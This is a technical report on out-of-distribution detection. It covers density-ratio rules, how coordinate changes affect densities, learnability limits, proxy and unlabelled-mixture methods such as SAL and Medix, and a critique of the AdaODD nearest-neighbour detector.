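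*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defends the Mahalanobis score, the distance to the nearest category's cloud of features, by assuming that outliers are uniform over the unit sphere and that each category's features follow a normal distribution with the same shape. The paper concludes that thresholding this distance is then the Neyman–Pearson test. This is only approximately true, because the ID density adds up contributions from all categories, while the score uses only the nearest. Two inputs with the same score can therefore have different densities if one of them lies between two categories. The assumed normal shape is also doubtful for real features.

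Whether real outliers are close to uniform in some feature space is an open question. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of a classifier's features. Using this density to detect outliers gave an AUROC of 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and 0.73 with the datasets swapped. They consider density in feature space competitive with established detectors. These results show that it can be useful, but they don't directly test whether the outliers are uniform.

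### Why coordinates change a density but not a ratio

Whether values are "spread evenly" depends on the scale of measurement. A laboratory might record a concentration directly, as its logarithm, or as its reciprocal, and all three carry the same information. Let $x$ in the running example be the logarithm, so the concentration is $e^x$ and its reciprocal is $e^{-x}$. Suppose the laboratory knows the ID density exactly on each scale and accepts the 95% of ID values where that density is highest.

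| Recorded quantity | Values of $x$ accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 47% |
| $e^x$ | −3.65 to 1.65 | 95% | 24% |
| $e^{-x}$ | −1.65 to 3.65 | 95% | 99.95% |

The samples are the same in every row, and so is the method, yet the FPR runs from almost the best possible to almost the worst. The cause is the change-of-variables formula. When an invertible function $f$ stretches the axis, it spreads the same probability over a greater length, so the density falls:

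$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|} .$$

For $f(x) = e^x$, the formula divides the ID density at $x$ by $e^x$. This lowers the density of large values and moves the peak to $x = -1$, so the accepted interval moves left, away from the outliers. Using the reciprocal, $e^{-x}$, moves the interval right, onto the outliers.

Changing the scale doesn't change a density ratio, because both densities are divided by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio rule therefore flags the same samples on all three scales and has an FPR of 24% on each.

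Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of coordinates can alter the density almost without limit. For any continuous function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, stretching the axis at each point by a factor of $p_{\text{ID}}(x)/s(x)$ makes the new density equal to $s(x)$. Someone who chose the coordinates could therefore make a perfectly learned density rank the inputs in almost any order. Replacing each value by its cumulative probability, $u = \Phi(x)$ in the running example, makes the ID density 1 everywhere, so it can no longer rank the inputs. The ratio of the outlier density to the ID density stays the same. At $x = 2$ it is about 14.8 on both scales, and on the new scale the outlier density is about 14.8 and the ID density is 1.

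Le Lan and Dinh are concerned that cameras and image processing apply transformations that nobody chose with outliers in mind, though they acknowledge that nobody chooses pixel values to defeat a detector. They illustrate the problem with an artificial image of many nearly black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they are so alike that their density equals that of the black ones, and a density threshold flags a particular dark grey instead. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a similar failure in searches for new particles, when a transformation closely aligns the distributions of ordinary events and the signal.

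Bishop's interpretation explains the failures in the table. A density threshold is equivalent to a ratio rule that assumes outliers are uniform on the recorded scale. Recording $e^x$ therefore assumes that outliers become more common as $x$ increases, which is roughly right in the running example, while recording $e^{-x}$ assumes the opposite. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform. In one dimension, the outliers' cumulative distribution function is such a transformation, and on that scale the ID density is exactly $1/r(x)$. Constructing it requires knowing the outlier distribution, which is the missing information.

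The protection holds only for invertible transformations. Recording only $|x|$ discards the sign, and a ratio computed from $|x|$ can't bring the false positive rate below the floor of 0.27. The ratio also needs an outlier density in its numerator. Le Lan and Dinh regard this density as an explicit guess about the outliers, whether it comes from a formula or from proxy outliers, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

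## Can the density ratio be estimated without labelled outliers?

Developers can't estimate the outlier density in the ratio from ID data alone unless they make strong assumptions about the outliers. In practice, they either choose a stand-in for that density or collect unlabelled inputs that include some outliers.

### What ID data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a learner that sees only ID data can do as well as one that knows the outliers. The learner receives $n$ ID examples and returns a rule $h_n$ for accepting or flagging inputs. If every mistake costs 1 and the outlier share is $\pi$, the rule's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

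$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\times\text{false alarm rate} + \pi\times\text{FPR}.$$

(Their version also counts ID inputs that the rule puts in the wrong category.) Let $R_\pi^*$ be the lowest risk among the rules that the learner may return. Detection is learnable for a family of distribution pairs if some learner satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\pi(h_n)\big] - R_\pi^* \le \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \to 0,$$

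for every pair in the family and every outlier share, with the same $\varepsilon_n$ throughout. Overlap doesn't count against the learner directly, because $R_\pi^*$ already includes the mistakes that nobody can avoid.

Fang and colleagues prove that no learner meets this standard for all pairs of ID and outlier distributions. The same training data are consistent with many outlier shares and distributions, which require different rules when the ID and outlier densities overlap.

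The outlier share alone is enough to defeat the learner. In the running example, the rule with the fewest mistakes flags values from 1.17 to 4.16 when half the inputs are outliers, and flags nothing when 1% are. The training data look the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires the lowest risk to change along a straight line as the share changes:

$$R_\pi^* = (1-\pi)R_0^* + \pi R_1^* .$$

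Accepting everything gives $R_0^* = 0$ and flagging everything gives $R_1^* = 0$, so the right-hand side is 0 at every share. But with an overlap of 0.17, the lowest risk at a share of one half is about 0.085.

This obstacle would remain even if the learner knew both densities, but it matters little for FPR95, where the required TPR fixes the threshold regardless of the share of outliers. The corresponding result for AUROC is more damaging because AUROC doesn't depend on that share. Suppose the outliers might centre on either 2 or −2. Ranking values from high to low gives an AUROC of 0.96 in one case, and the reverse ranking gives 0.96 in the other. A learner with only ID data can't tell which case it faces. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.93 in both cases, but more ID data will never close the gap to 0.96. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm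 to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that learning can fail even when the supports are disjoint, meaning that ID data and outliers occupy separate regions. This holds even for "non-uniform" learning, an easier goal in which the number of samples needed may depend on the distributions and have no limit known in advance. In one of their examples, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a learner cannot identify the missing number from any finite ID sample. They also show that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below $\pi(1-\pi)$ across all pairs of ID and outlier distributions with disjoint supports. At an outlier share of 10%, that bound is 0.09, barely below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything.

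Learning becomes possible if the developer knows more about how the two regions or densities behave.

| Known in addition to disjoint supports | What the learner accepts | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum gap $\tau$ between ID data and outliers | Everything within $\tau$ of a training sample | Yes |
| A limit on how sharply the outlier density can change | Small balls around the training samples | Yes |
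| A limit on how sharply the ID density can change | Regions where the estimated ID density is high enough | Yes |
| The ID region is convex | The convex hull of the training samples | Only in one dimension |
| The ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | The convex hull of the training samples | Yes |

"Yes" means non-uniform learning is possible. In the first three rows, a known limit on the diameter of the ID region also determines the required sample size in advance. Convexity alone is not enough in two dimensions because almost all ID inputs might lie on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample touches that edge only at the sampled points, so it misses almost all ID inputs.

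The learner in the first row is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ and distance threshold $\tau$. It does not need a density ratio, since the ratio is either zero or infinite when the supports are disjoint.

Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that learning can still be possible despite overlap if the learner knows the outlier share, because the learner no longer has to return one rule for all shares. A learner told that half the inputs are outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$ can flag inputs between 1.17 and 4.16. Knowing the share doesn't help if the outliers might centre on either 2 or −2, so the range of possible outlier distributions must also be narrow.

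### Stand-ins for the outlier density

One way to narrow the range is to guess a density $q(x)$ for outliers and rank inputs by $q(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. Zhang and Wischik call $q$ an "OOD proxy" and argue that many detectors are in effect ratio rules with different proxies. A plain density threshold uses a constant as its proxy, and Serrà and colleagues' correction uses the density implied by a file compressor.

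Zhang and Wischik also apply their framework to detectors that flag an input when the classifier's category probabilities are spread out, as measured by their entropy $H(x)$. The implied proxy is proportional to $e^{H(x)}p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. The same method turns almost any score $S(x)$ into a ratio, with a proxy proportional to $e^{-S(x)}p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. A developer can therefore use the framework to identify the assumptions about outliers behind each detector, but not to determine which detector is good.

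The guess can be quite wrong and still work. In the table, the true outliers still follow $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, and each rule has a TPR of 95%. The second number in each pair is a standard deviation.

| Stand-in | Values flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, the true density | 1.64 to 3.69 | 24% |
| $\mathcal{N}(3,1)$ | Above 1.64 | 24% |
| $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ | Below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 47% |
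| $\mathcal{N}(-2,1/2)$ | −3.69 to −1.64 | 100% |

The stand-in $\mathcal{N}(3,1)$ has the wrong mean and twice the right standard deviation, but it puts outliers on the correct side. The broad stand-in centred on 0 results in the same rule as the fixed threshold. A stand-in that confidently puts outliers on the wrong side does far worse than the broad one.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made a stand-in for labelled outliers from the ID data. They wanted to detect DNA from bacteria that were not among a classifier's training classes. Their ID data were 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and their test outliers were fragments of the same length from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A network that predicts each letter from those before it gives a density for the whole fragment. Used as a score,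 this density had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, a general property of a genome that is a poor guide to whether the bacterium is a known one.

The background model has the same architecture but trains on ID fragments with typically 10% to 20% of the letters replaced at random. The replacements destroy the longer patterns that distinguish the known bacteria but leave the overall composition mostly intact. Dividing the original model's density by the background model's therefore largely cancels the effect of composition. The AUROC rose to 0.755, and with one kind of error held at 20%, the other fell from 66% to 47%. The same method reversed the failure on house numbers described earlier, raising the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.93.

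Ren and colleagues did use some labelled outliers to get the genomic result. They chose the replacement rate on another 60 classes, which were discovered between 2011 and 2016 and don't appear in the final test. A developer with no outliers would have to tune the rate on simulated ones, which Ren and colleagues also tried.

The other common proxy for outliers is a large collection of unrelated real images. Zhang and Wischik cite evidence that these work better than altered ID images. They suspect this is because the real images resemble the test outliers more, or partly overlap with them. They leave open how well any proxy works on new kinds of outlier.

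### Estimating a ratio with a classifier

A developer who has samples from a stand-in doesn't need to model either density. Draw equal numbers of stand-in samples and ID samples, label them $O=1$ and $O=0$, and train a classifier to predict the label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = \frac{P(O=1 \mid x)\,p(x)/P(O=1)}{P(O=0 \mid x)\,p(x)/P(O=0)} = \frac{P(O=1 \mid x)}{P(O=0 \mid x)},$$

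where $p(x)$ is the density of the pooled samples. It cancels, and so do the two label probabilities, because both are one half. With unequal sample sizes, a constant factor remains, which changes the cutoff but not the ranking. If the stand-in were the true outlier density of the running example, a perfect classifier would give $x=2$ a probability of 0.937 of being an outlier. The odds are then 0.937 to 0.063, or 14.8 to 1, which is the density ratio at that value.

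In their work on class ratio estimation, Zhang and colleagues trained such a classifier with 300,000 varied small images as the stand-in, after removing images from the CIFAR categories. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 98.2% on house numbers and 85.9% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it was 64.4%. They also tried a stand-in made by cropping ID images and enlarging the crops, which keeps local texture but loses the whole object. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this did about as well on house numbers (98.0%), but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 54.7%, little better than guessing. Good results on far outliers are therefore weak evidence that a stand-in will work on near ones.

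The derivation assumes a perfect classifier, but a real one learns the ratio only where it has training samples. If the two samples hardly overlap, many different classifiers separate them perfectly, and their outputs away from the samples are close to arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by adding the same random noise to both samples. The problem can be serious. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ID fragments from randomly altered ones, which in principle estimates the same ratio as their two density models. Its AUROC was 0.635, against 0.755 for the density models. On pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the outliers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.455, against 0.994 for the density models. The networks' different architectures may explain part of the gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that features useful for spotting altered inputs may not be useful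 for spotting outliers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* tackles this weakness in road scenes, where a detector must find unknown objects pixel by pixel. The researchers cut objects out of a general photograph collection, pasted them into street scenes and trained a small classifier to tell the pasted pixels from the original ones. Instead of a single probability, their classifier outputs two amounts of evidence, $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{ID}}$, neither of them negative. The estimated ratio is

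$$\hat r(x) = \frac{e_{\text{out}}(x)+1}{e_{\text{ID}}(x)+1}.$$

For pixels unlike anything in training, both amounts should be small, which keeps the ratio near 1.

Averaged over five test sets, this change lowered the error rate from 4.41% for an ordinary classifier to 2.50%. The paper calls this rate FPR, but it appears to be the share of known pixels flagged by mistake when the detector finds 95% of the outlier pixels, which this report calls a false alarm rate. The rate fell most, from 6.63% to 1.20%, on a set of real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ a good deal from the pasted objects. The 2.50% average is the lowest in the paper's comparison, although most rival methods had results for only some of the five sets.

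This kind of caution makes the estimate worse when a confident answer is correct. The paper illustrates overconfidence with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, centred on −0.4 and 0.4. An ordinary classifier gives confident answers at $x=6$, far from its training data, but the true ratio there is about 120, so its confidence is justified in this example. The more cautious estimate is better when the stand-in differs from the real outliers, as it usually does.

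### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

A detector in use receives real outliers all the time, mixed with ID inputs and without labels. If a fraction $\pi$ of these inputs are outliers, their density is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x).$$

Dividing by the ID density gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,r(x).$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(x)$ whenever $\pi$ is above 0, so both ratios rank inputs identically. Blanchard, Lee and Scott built a theory of novelty detection on this relation in 2010. A classifier trained to distinguish ID samples from unlabelled inputs estimates the ratio on the left, up to a constant. With enough samples, setting its threshold to accept 95% of fresh ID data gives the lowest possible FPR at that TPR, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This FPR is 24% in the running example. The developer needs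 neither labelled outliers nor the value of $\pi$.

Zhang and colleagues added ID images to their stand-in set to make sure it covered the ID region. This makes the stand-in a mixture, but by the same relation, the ideal ranking does not change.

In practice, estimation is difficult because rare outliers barely change the mixture. For the running example, the table gives the ratio of mixture density to ID density at three values, and how many of 1,000 unlabelled inputs are expected to fall in the interval that the best rule flags.

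| Outlier share | Ratio at 0 | Ratio at 2 | Highest ratio | Inputs from 1.64 to 3.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 57 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.38 | 3.8 | 121 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 406 |

The excess in that interval is obvious when outliers make up 10% of the unlabelled inputs. At 1%, the excess is seven inputs, about the same as the random variation in a count of 50, so a classifier trained on 1,000 unlabelled inputs would have almost nothing to learn from.

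With enough data, the outlier share can also be estimated from the mixture. The ratio falls to $1-\pi$ where outliers practically never occur, as at 0 in the running example, so one minus its lowest value gives an estimate of the share. This estimate is too low if outliers occur everywhere that ID inputs do. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest using unlabelled test inputs in a similar way to relax their own setting. Unlabelled data can thus supply the outlier distribution and the outlier share, the two pieces of information whose absence leads to the impossibility results.

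### Filtering the mixture first

Recent methods for images first try to pick out the outliers, so that the final classifier trains on a purer sample instead of the whole mixture. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, SAL ("Separate And Learn"), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

SAL starts from an ordinary classifier trained on labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input, it computes a gradient, which describes how the classifier's weights would change if it trained on that input with its own prediction as the label. SAL subtracts the average ID gradient from each of these gradients and finds the single direction along which the differences are largest overall. An input's filter score is the squared length of its difference along that direction. Inputs that score above a threshold, such as the value that 95% of ID data stay below,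 become candidate outliers. SAL then trains a second classifier to distinguish the candidates from ID data.

Du and colleagues prove upper bounds on both of the filter's errors, the share of ID inputs it picks by mistake and the share of outliers it misses. Both errors are small if there are enough labelled and unlabelled data, the original classifier can fit ID data almost perfectly, and the mixture differs from the ID data by more than a stated amount. Under similar conditions, the final classifier's risk is close to that of the best classifier of its type. The bound on this risk has a term proportional to $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 9 at an outlier share of 10% and 99 at 1%, so the guarantee weakens as outliers become rare. The guarantee also compares SAL only with that best classifier, whose own FPR can still be high when the densities overlap.

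In experiments, SAL performed far better than detectors trained on ID data alone. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and an outlier share of 10%, its FPR95, defined as in this report, averaged 1.88% over five outlier sets. The average was 7.80% for WOODS, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled mixtures, and 46.40% for a strong nearest-neighbour detector that uses no unlabelled data. On the scenes in Places365, the hardest of the five sets for WOODS, SAL accepted 3.5% of the outliers and WOODS accepted 30%.

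These conditions are favourable because each unlabelled mixture contained outliers from the same dataset as the test. The five sets also consist of house numbers, scenes and textures, which are mostly far outliers for CIFAR. SAL's figures show how much a detector can gain from training on samples of the kinds of outliers it will encounter in use. They can't be compared directly with results on kinds of outliers that were absent from the training data.

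The filter is less accurate than the final figures suggest. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and textures as the outliers in the mixture, it wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID inputs and missed 30% of the outliers. If outliers made up 10% of the mixture, about a third of the candidate set would be ID inputs at those rates. For CIFAR-10, the rates were 1.8% and 17%, which would reduce the ID share to about a sixth. The final classifier can evidently tolerate considerable contamination.

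*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second step but replaces the filter. The new filter takes the coordinate-wise median of the unlabelled gradients and measures its distance from the average ID gradient. It then calculates how much closer leaving out each input in turn would bring the median to that average, removes the inputs with the largest effect, and repeats until the distance stops changing much. A median suits this task because a minority of extreme values can't move it far. Abbas and colleagues also avoid assuming that every training batch contains a fixed proportion of outliers, an assumption they attribute to SAL and WOODS.

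Their error bounds apply to an ideal filter, which finds the best possible subset and knows how many ID inputs the mixture contains. The actual algorithm only approximates it. With unlimited data, the bound on the share of ID inputs that the ideal filter discards is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This follows from counting alone. A filter that keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs discards one ID input for every outlier it keeps, so its error can't exceed the number of outliers divided by the number of ID inputs, however it chooses. The bound on the share of outliers that the filter keeps includes the term

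$$\frac{1-\pi}{2\pi},$$

which is 4.5 at an outlier share of 10%. Since no share can exceed 1, the bound carries no information until $\pi$ passes one third, and the theorem stops at one half. The theory thus gives little reason to expect the filter to work when outliers are rare, and the case for Medix rests on its experiments.

Those experiments used mixtures in which half the inputs were outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average FPR95 was 0.80%, compared with 3.40% for WOODS. With CIFAR-100, it was 5.42%, compared with 6.74% for WOODS. The main comparisons leave out SAL, whose figure of 1.88% on CIFAR-100 comes from a different outlier share, so these results don't show which filter is better. Abbas and colleagues also chose two of the filter's settings to maximise detection performance, which a developer without labelled outliers couldn't measure.

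### Why the unlabelled sample must be a random draw

The mixture derivation depends on how the unlabelled inputs were collected. Abbas and colleagues assume that each unlabelled input is independently ID with probability $1-\pi$ and an outlier with probability $\pi$. The ID inputs must also follow the training distribution, and later outliers must resemble those in the mixture.

Suppose instead that an input $x$ enters the stored sample with probability $s(x)$. The density of the stored inputs is then proportional to $s(x)\,p_{\text{mix}}(x)$, and dividing by the ID density gives

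$$\frac{p_{\text{stored}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} \;\propto\; s(x)\,\big[(1-\pi) + \pi\,r(x)\big].$$

If $s(x)$ is the same for every input, it rescales the ratio without changing the ranking. Otherwise the classifier learns which inputs were more likely to be selected as well as which are outliers. For example, if a hospital saves unlabelled scans only from its emergency department, ID scans that are common there will be overrepresented, and its detector will learn to flag them even if no outlier looks like them. If a detector stores only inputs it has already classified as unlikely to be ID, $s(x)$ depends on its earlier decisions, and the derivation no longer guarantees the right ranking.

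## How does a rule with high- and low-confidence reference samples work?

The AdaODD detector uses two reference sets. The high-confidence set holds the features of the training data. The low-confidence set starts empty and fills up with test inputs whose scores mark them as unlikely to be ID. Because the detector selects these inputs by score, the mixture argument above does not cover it. Nobody checks the stored inputs, so some of them are ID. The network never changes during use.

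### From one input to the next

AdaODD handles each new input in three steps:

1. Compute the weighted nearest-neighbour score $S(x)$ given earlier, searching both sets together. Training features have weight 1 and suspects have weight $\kappa$.
2. Accept the input as ID if $S(x)$ is above the usual 95% threshold $\lambda$, and flag it otherwise.
3. Store the input as a suspect with weight $\kappa$ if $S(x) < \gamma\lambda$, or as an ID sample with weight 1 if $S(x) > \lambda/\gamma$.

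Zhang and colleagues motivate AdaODD with the threshold that moves from 1.96 to 1.35. The method keeps its threshold $\lambda$ fixed and instead changes the score of any input that has suspects among its neighbours.

Scores are negative, so a margin $\gamma$ above 1 puts the two storage limits on either side of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=-1$ and $\gamma=1.5$, the detector stores inputs that score below −1.5 as suspects and those above −0.67 as ID samples. It still classifies inputs that score in between but doesn't store them.

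The running example shows roughly what enters each set at the start. In one dimension, the average distance to the nearest $k$ values of a large sample is roughly inversely proportional to the density, so the exact ID density can replace the score. The table uses $\gamma=1.5$.

| Distance from 0 | Decision | Stored as | Share of ID values | Share of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.74 | Accept | ID sample, weight 1 | 92% | 30% |
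| 1.74 to 1.96 | Accept | Not stored | 3% | 17% |
| 1.96 to 2.16 | Flag | Not stored | 2% | 16% |
| Above 2.16 | Flag | Suspect, weight $\kappa$ | 3% | 38% |

The first suspects all lie beyond 2.16, while the outliers that the detector wrongly accepts lie below 1.96, so suspects can help only if the detector stores new ones at lower values. With 5,000 training values and $k=100$, the neighbours of an input at 1.9 extend about 0.15 to either side, not far enough to reach a suspect at 2.16. An input at 2.0 has a slightly wider neighbourhood, which does reach that suspect. The score at 2.0 may then fall far enough for the detector to store that input as a suspect too, which would affect the score at 1.9.

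Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma=1.5$ and $\kappa=5$ for CIFAR-10, and $\gamma=1$ and $\kappa=10$ for ImageNet. At $\gamma=1$ the two storage limits coincide with the threshold, so the detector stores practically every input, either as a suspect or as an ID sample. This seems to conflict with their warning that storing all test inputs adds noise. They report that on ImageNet a margin above 1.5 kept every outlier out of the store. This may be partly because vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. If $\lambda$ were −1.4, a margin of 1.5 would put the storage limit at −2.1, which no input could reach while the low-confidence set is empty.

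They also tried two other ways of combining the neighbours. Using only the $k$-th neighbour gave the lowest FPR, but the detector recognised ID images poorly. The median kept ID accuracy high but caught fewer outliers. Sun and colleagues had found that the $k$-th distance and the average perform about equally well when all neighbours are training samples. Weights change that comparison because a single suspect in $k$-th place multiplies the whole score by $\kappa$, but in an average it affects only one of the $k$ terms.

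### Why suspects need a larger weight

The AdaODD paper explains the weight with a small example. The new input is an outlier at $(2,2)$, the threshold is −1, and $k=1$. With only the training points $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ stored, the nearest is $(1,1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2$. The score is −1.41, which is below the threshold, so the detector correctly flags the input.

A stored outlier added at $(2.5,2.5)$ becomes the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.71. If it has weight 1, the score rises to −0.71 and the detector accepts the input. Storing a correctly identified outlier has caused a false positive, because closeness to any stored point counts as evidence that the input is ID.

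With weight $\kappa$, the score is $-0.71\kappa$, which falls below −1 once $\kappa$ exceeds $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). At $\kappa=5$ the score is −3.5 and the detector flags the input again.

The example leaves out the scaling step. Scaling to length 1 would make $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$ identical, because they lie in the same direction from the origin, and $(0,0)$ has no direction, so it cannot be scaled. These points could not occur as scaled vectors, but the weights and distances are calculated the same way.

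Zhang and colleagues found that a larger $\kappa$ always improved outlier detection and worsened recognition of ID inputs. They write that, in the limit of an infinite weight, one suspect sample among the $k$ neighbours is enough to flag an input.

### The derivation

Sun and colleagues justify the plain nearest-neighbour score by assuming that outliers occur only where the ID density is low and are spread evenly there. Outliers in the dense part of the training data violate this assumption, so AdaODD needs a different justification.

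Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that a score should be proportional to the log probability that $x$ is ID, given both reference sets. They write it as a sum over the high-confidence set $H$ and the low-confidence set $L$:

$$S(x) \;\propto\; \sum_{x_i\in H}\log p^{\text{hc}}(x\mid x_i)\;+\;\sum_{x_j\in L}\log p^{\text{lc}}(x\mid x_j).$$

Both densities describe ID inputs. The first is the density of ID inputs around a training sample, and the second is the density of ID inputs around a suspect. The next assumption is that both fall exponentially with distance, and faster around a suspect:

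$$p^{\text{hc}}(x\mid x_i)\propto e^{-a\lVert x-x_i\rVert},\qquad p^{\text{lc}}(x\mid x_j)\propto e^{-b\lVert x-x_j\rVert},\qquad 0<a<b.$$

Taking logarithms turns each term into a negative distance multiplied by $a$ or $b$. Keeping only the $k$ nearest neighbours and dividing by $a$ then gives training samples weight 1 and suspects weight $\kappa=b/a$, which is AdaODD's rule.

The derivation shows where the formula comes from but supports it only weakly. One problem is that it replaces the sum over all reference samples with a sum over the $k$ nearest. An ordinary density estimate adds up the samples' contributions before taking the logarithm, so distant samples contribute almost nothing and can be left out. Here the logarithm is taken before the sum, so the most distant samples contribute the largest terms, and leaving them out does not approximate the original score.

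The proportionality signs also omit constants that matter. A density must integrate to 1, so one that falls faster must start higher. In one dimension the two densities are $\tfrac{a}{2}e^{-a r}$ and $\tfrac{b}{2}e^{-b r}$ at distance $r$. With $a=1$ and $b=5$, the density around a suspect is higher than the density around a training sample at any distance below 0.40. Zhang and colleagues choose $a<b$ so that a nearby suspect counts less in favour of ID than a nearby training sample, but with the normalised densities it counts more at short distances. The fixed threshold can't correct for the missing constants, because the number of suspects among the neighbours differs from input to input.

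AdaODD adds a second ID term, which is never positive and rises towards zero as the input approaches a suspect. The result is not a density ratio, because a log ratio subtracts the log density of outliers and so falls as the input approaches known outliers.

### The arguments for separated and overlapping distributions

Zhang and colleagues argue that AdaODD reduces to the ordinary rule for ID inputs in the well-separated case, where outliers come from $\mathcal{N}(10,1/2)$. They reason that where the ID density is high, the density $p^{\text{lc}}$ is very small, so its logarithm is approximately zero.

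The logarithm of a very small number is a large negative number. At $x=0$, for example, the natural log of that outlier density is about −200, and a term of this size would make the detector flag ordinary ID values. The conclusion still holds because all $k$ nearest neighbours of an ID input are training samples, so the sum over suspects has no terms and equals zero.

For outliers in the separated case, they expect both sums to be strongly negative. This holds for the first outlier near 10, whose neighbours are all distant training values. Once the store contains enough suspects near 10, the neighbours of a new outlier there are all close suspects. The training samples then no longer contribute, and only $\kappa$ can keep the score below the threshold.

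They argue that when the densities overlap, either sum can be enough to flag an input, because the input is far from the training samples or because it has enough suspects close by. Having many suspects nearby lowers the score, but their closeness counteracts this.

A more convincing account is available for feature vectors with many dimensions, where an input's nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances. If they are all at distance $d$ and a fraction $f$ of them are suspects, the score is

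$$S(x) \approx -d\,\big[1+(\kappa-1)f\big].$$

The distance $d$ reflects how densely stored samples surround the input, and $f$ estimates how common suspects are near it. If the suspects were a sample of outliers, $f$ would rise with the density ratio. AdaODD thus combines the old score with a rough estimate of the ratio.

Suppose an outlier lies among the training data, and its distance to its neighbours is half the threshold. The plain detector accepts it. AdaODD flags it if more than a quarter of its neighbours are suspects with $\kappa=5$, or more than a ninth with $\kappa=10$. AdaODD also flags an ID input in the same place, because it has the same neighbours.

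### Suspects that are too close

If the stored outlier moves from $(2.5,2.5)$ to $(2.05,2.05)$, its distance from the input at $(2,2)$ falls to 0.07. With $\kappa=5$, the score is then −0.35 and the detector accepts the input, which it would have flagged without the stored outlier. Correcting this error takes a weight above 14. If the two points coincide, no finite weight helps because the distance is zero.

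A score based on a true ratio behaves differently. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, study a related problem, in which a classifier should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. They split the training data into samples that the classifier gets right and samples that it gets wrong, then search each group separately. If $u_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest correct sample and $v_k$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest wrong one, their score, called Δ-KNN, is

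$$s(x) = -\log u_k + \log v_k = \log\frac{v_k}{u_k}.$$

The logarithms come from the standard nearest-neighbour estimate of a density. In $D$ dimensions, a ball that reaches the $k$-th nearest of $n$ samples has a volume proportional to $u_k^D$, so the density is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,u_k^D)$ and its logarithm is $-D\log u_k$ plus a constant. Subtracting the corresponding log density for $v_k$ gives $D\log(v_k/u_k)$ plus a constant, which ranks inputs exactly as $s(x)$ does. Heng and Soh prove that the score approaches the Neyman–Pearson optimum as both groups grow, provided that $k$ also grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of each group. They caution that these conditions may be hard to meet with limited data. In practice they average the log distances over the $k$ nearest neighbours, which worked better.

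The same formula can compare ID samples with known outliers. The table shows both scores for the input at $(2,2)$, with $k=1$ and the nearest training point at $(1,1)$.

| Stored outlier | Distance from input | AdaODD score, $\kappa=5$ | AdaODD decision at −1 | Δ-KNN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 2.9) | 1.27 | −6.4 | Flag | −0.1 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | −3.5 | Flag | −0.7 |
| (2.2, 2.2) | 0.28 | −1.4 | Flag | −1.6 |
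| (2.05, 2.05) | 0.07 | −0.4 | Accept | −3.0 |

As the known outlier gets closer, Δ-KNN treats the input as more suspicious and AdaODD treats it as less so.

A larger $k$ softens the problem but does not reverse the trend. Suppose all $k$ neighbours are training samples and the farthest is at distance $e_k$. A new suspect at a smaller distance $d$ takes the farthest neighbour's place, and the score changes by

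$$-\frac{\kappa d - e_k}{k}.$$

The score falls only if $d$ is greater than $e_k/\kappa$. With $\kappa=5$, a suspect with $d < e_k/5$ raises the score. The penalty is greatest when the suspect is just inside the neighbourhood and disappears when it is just outside.

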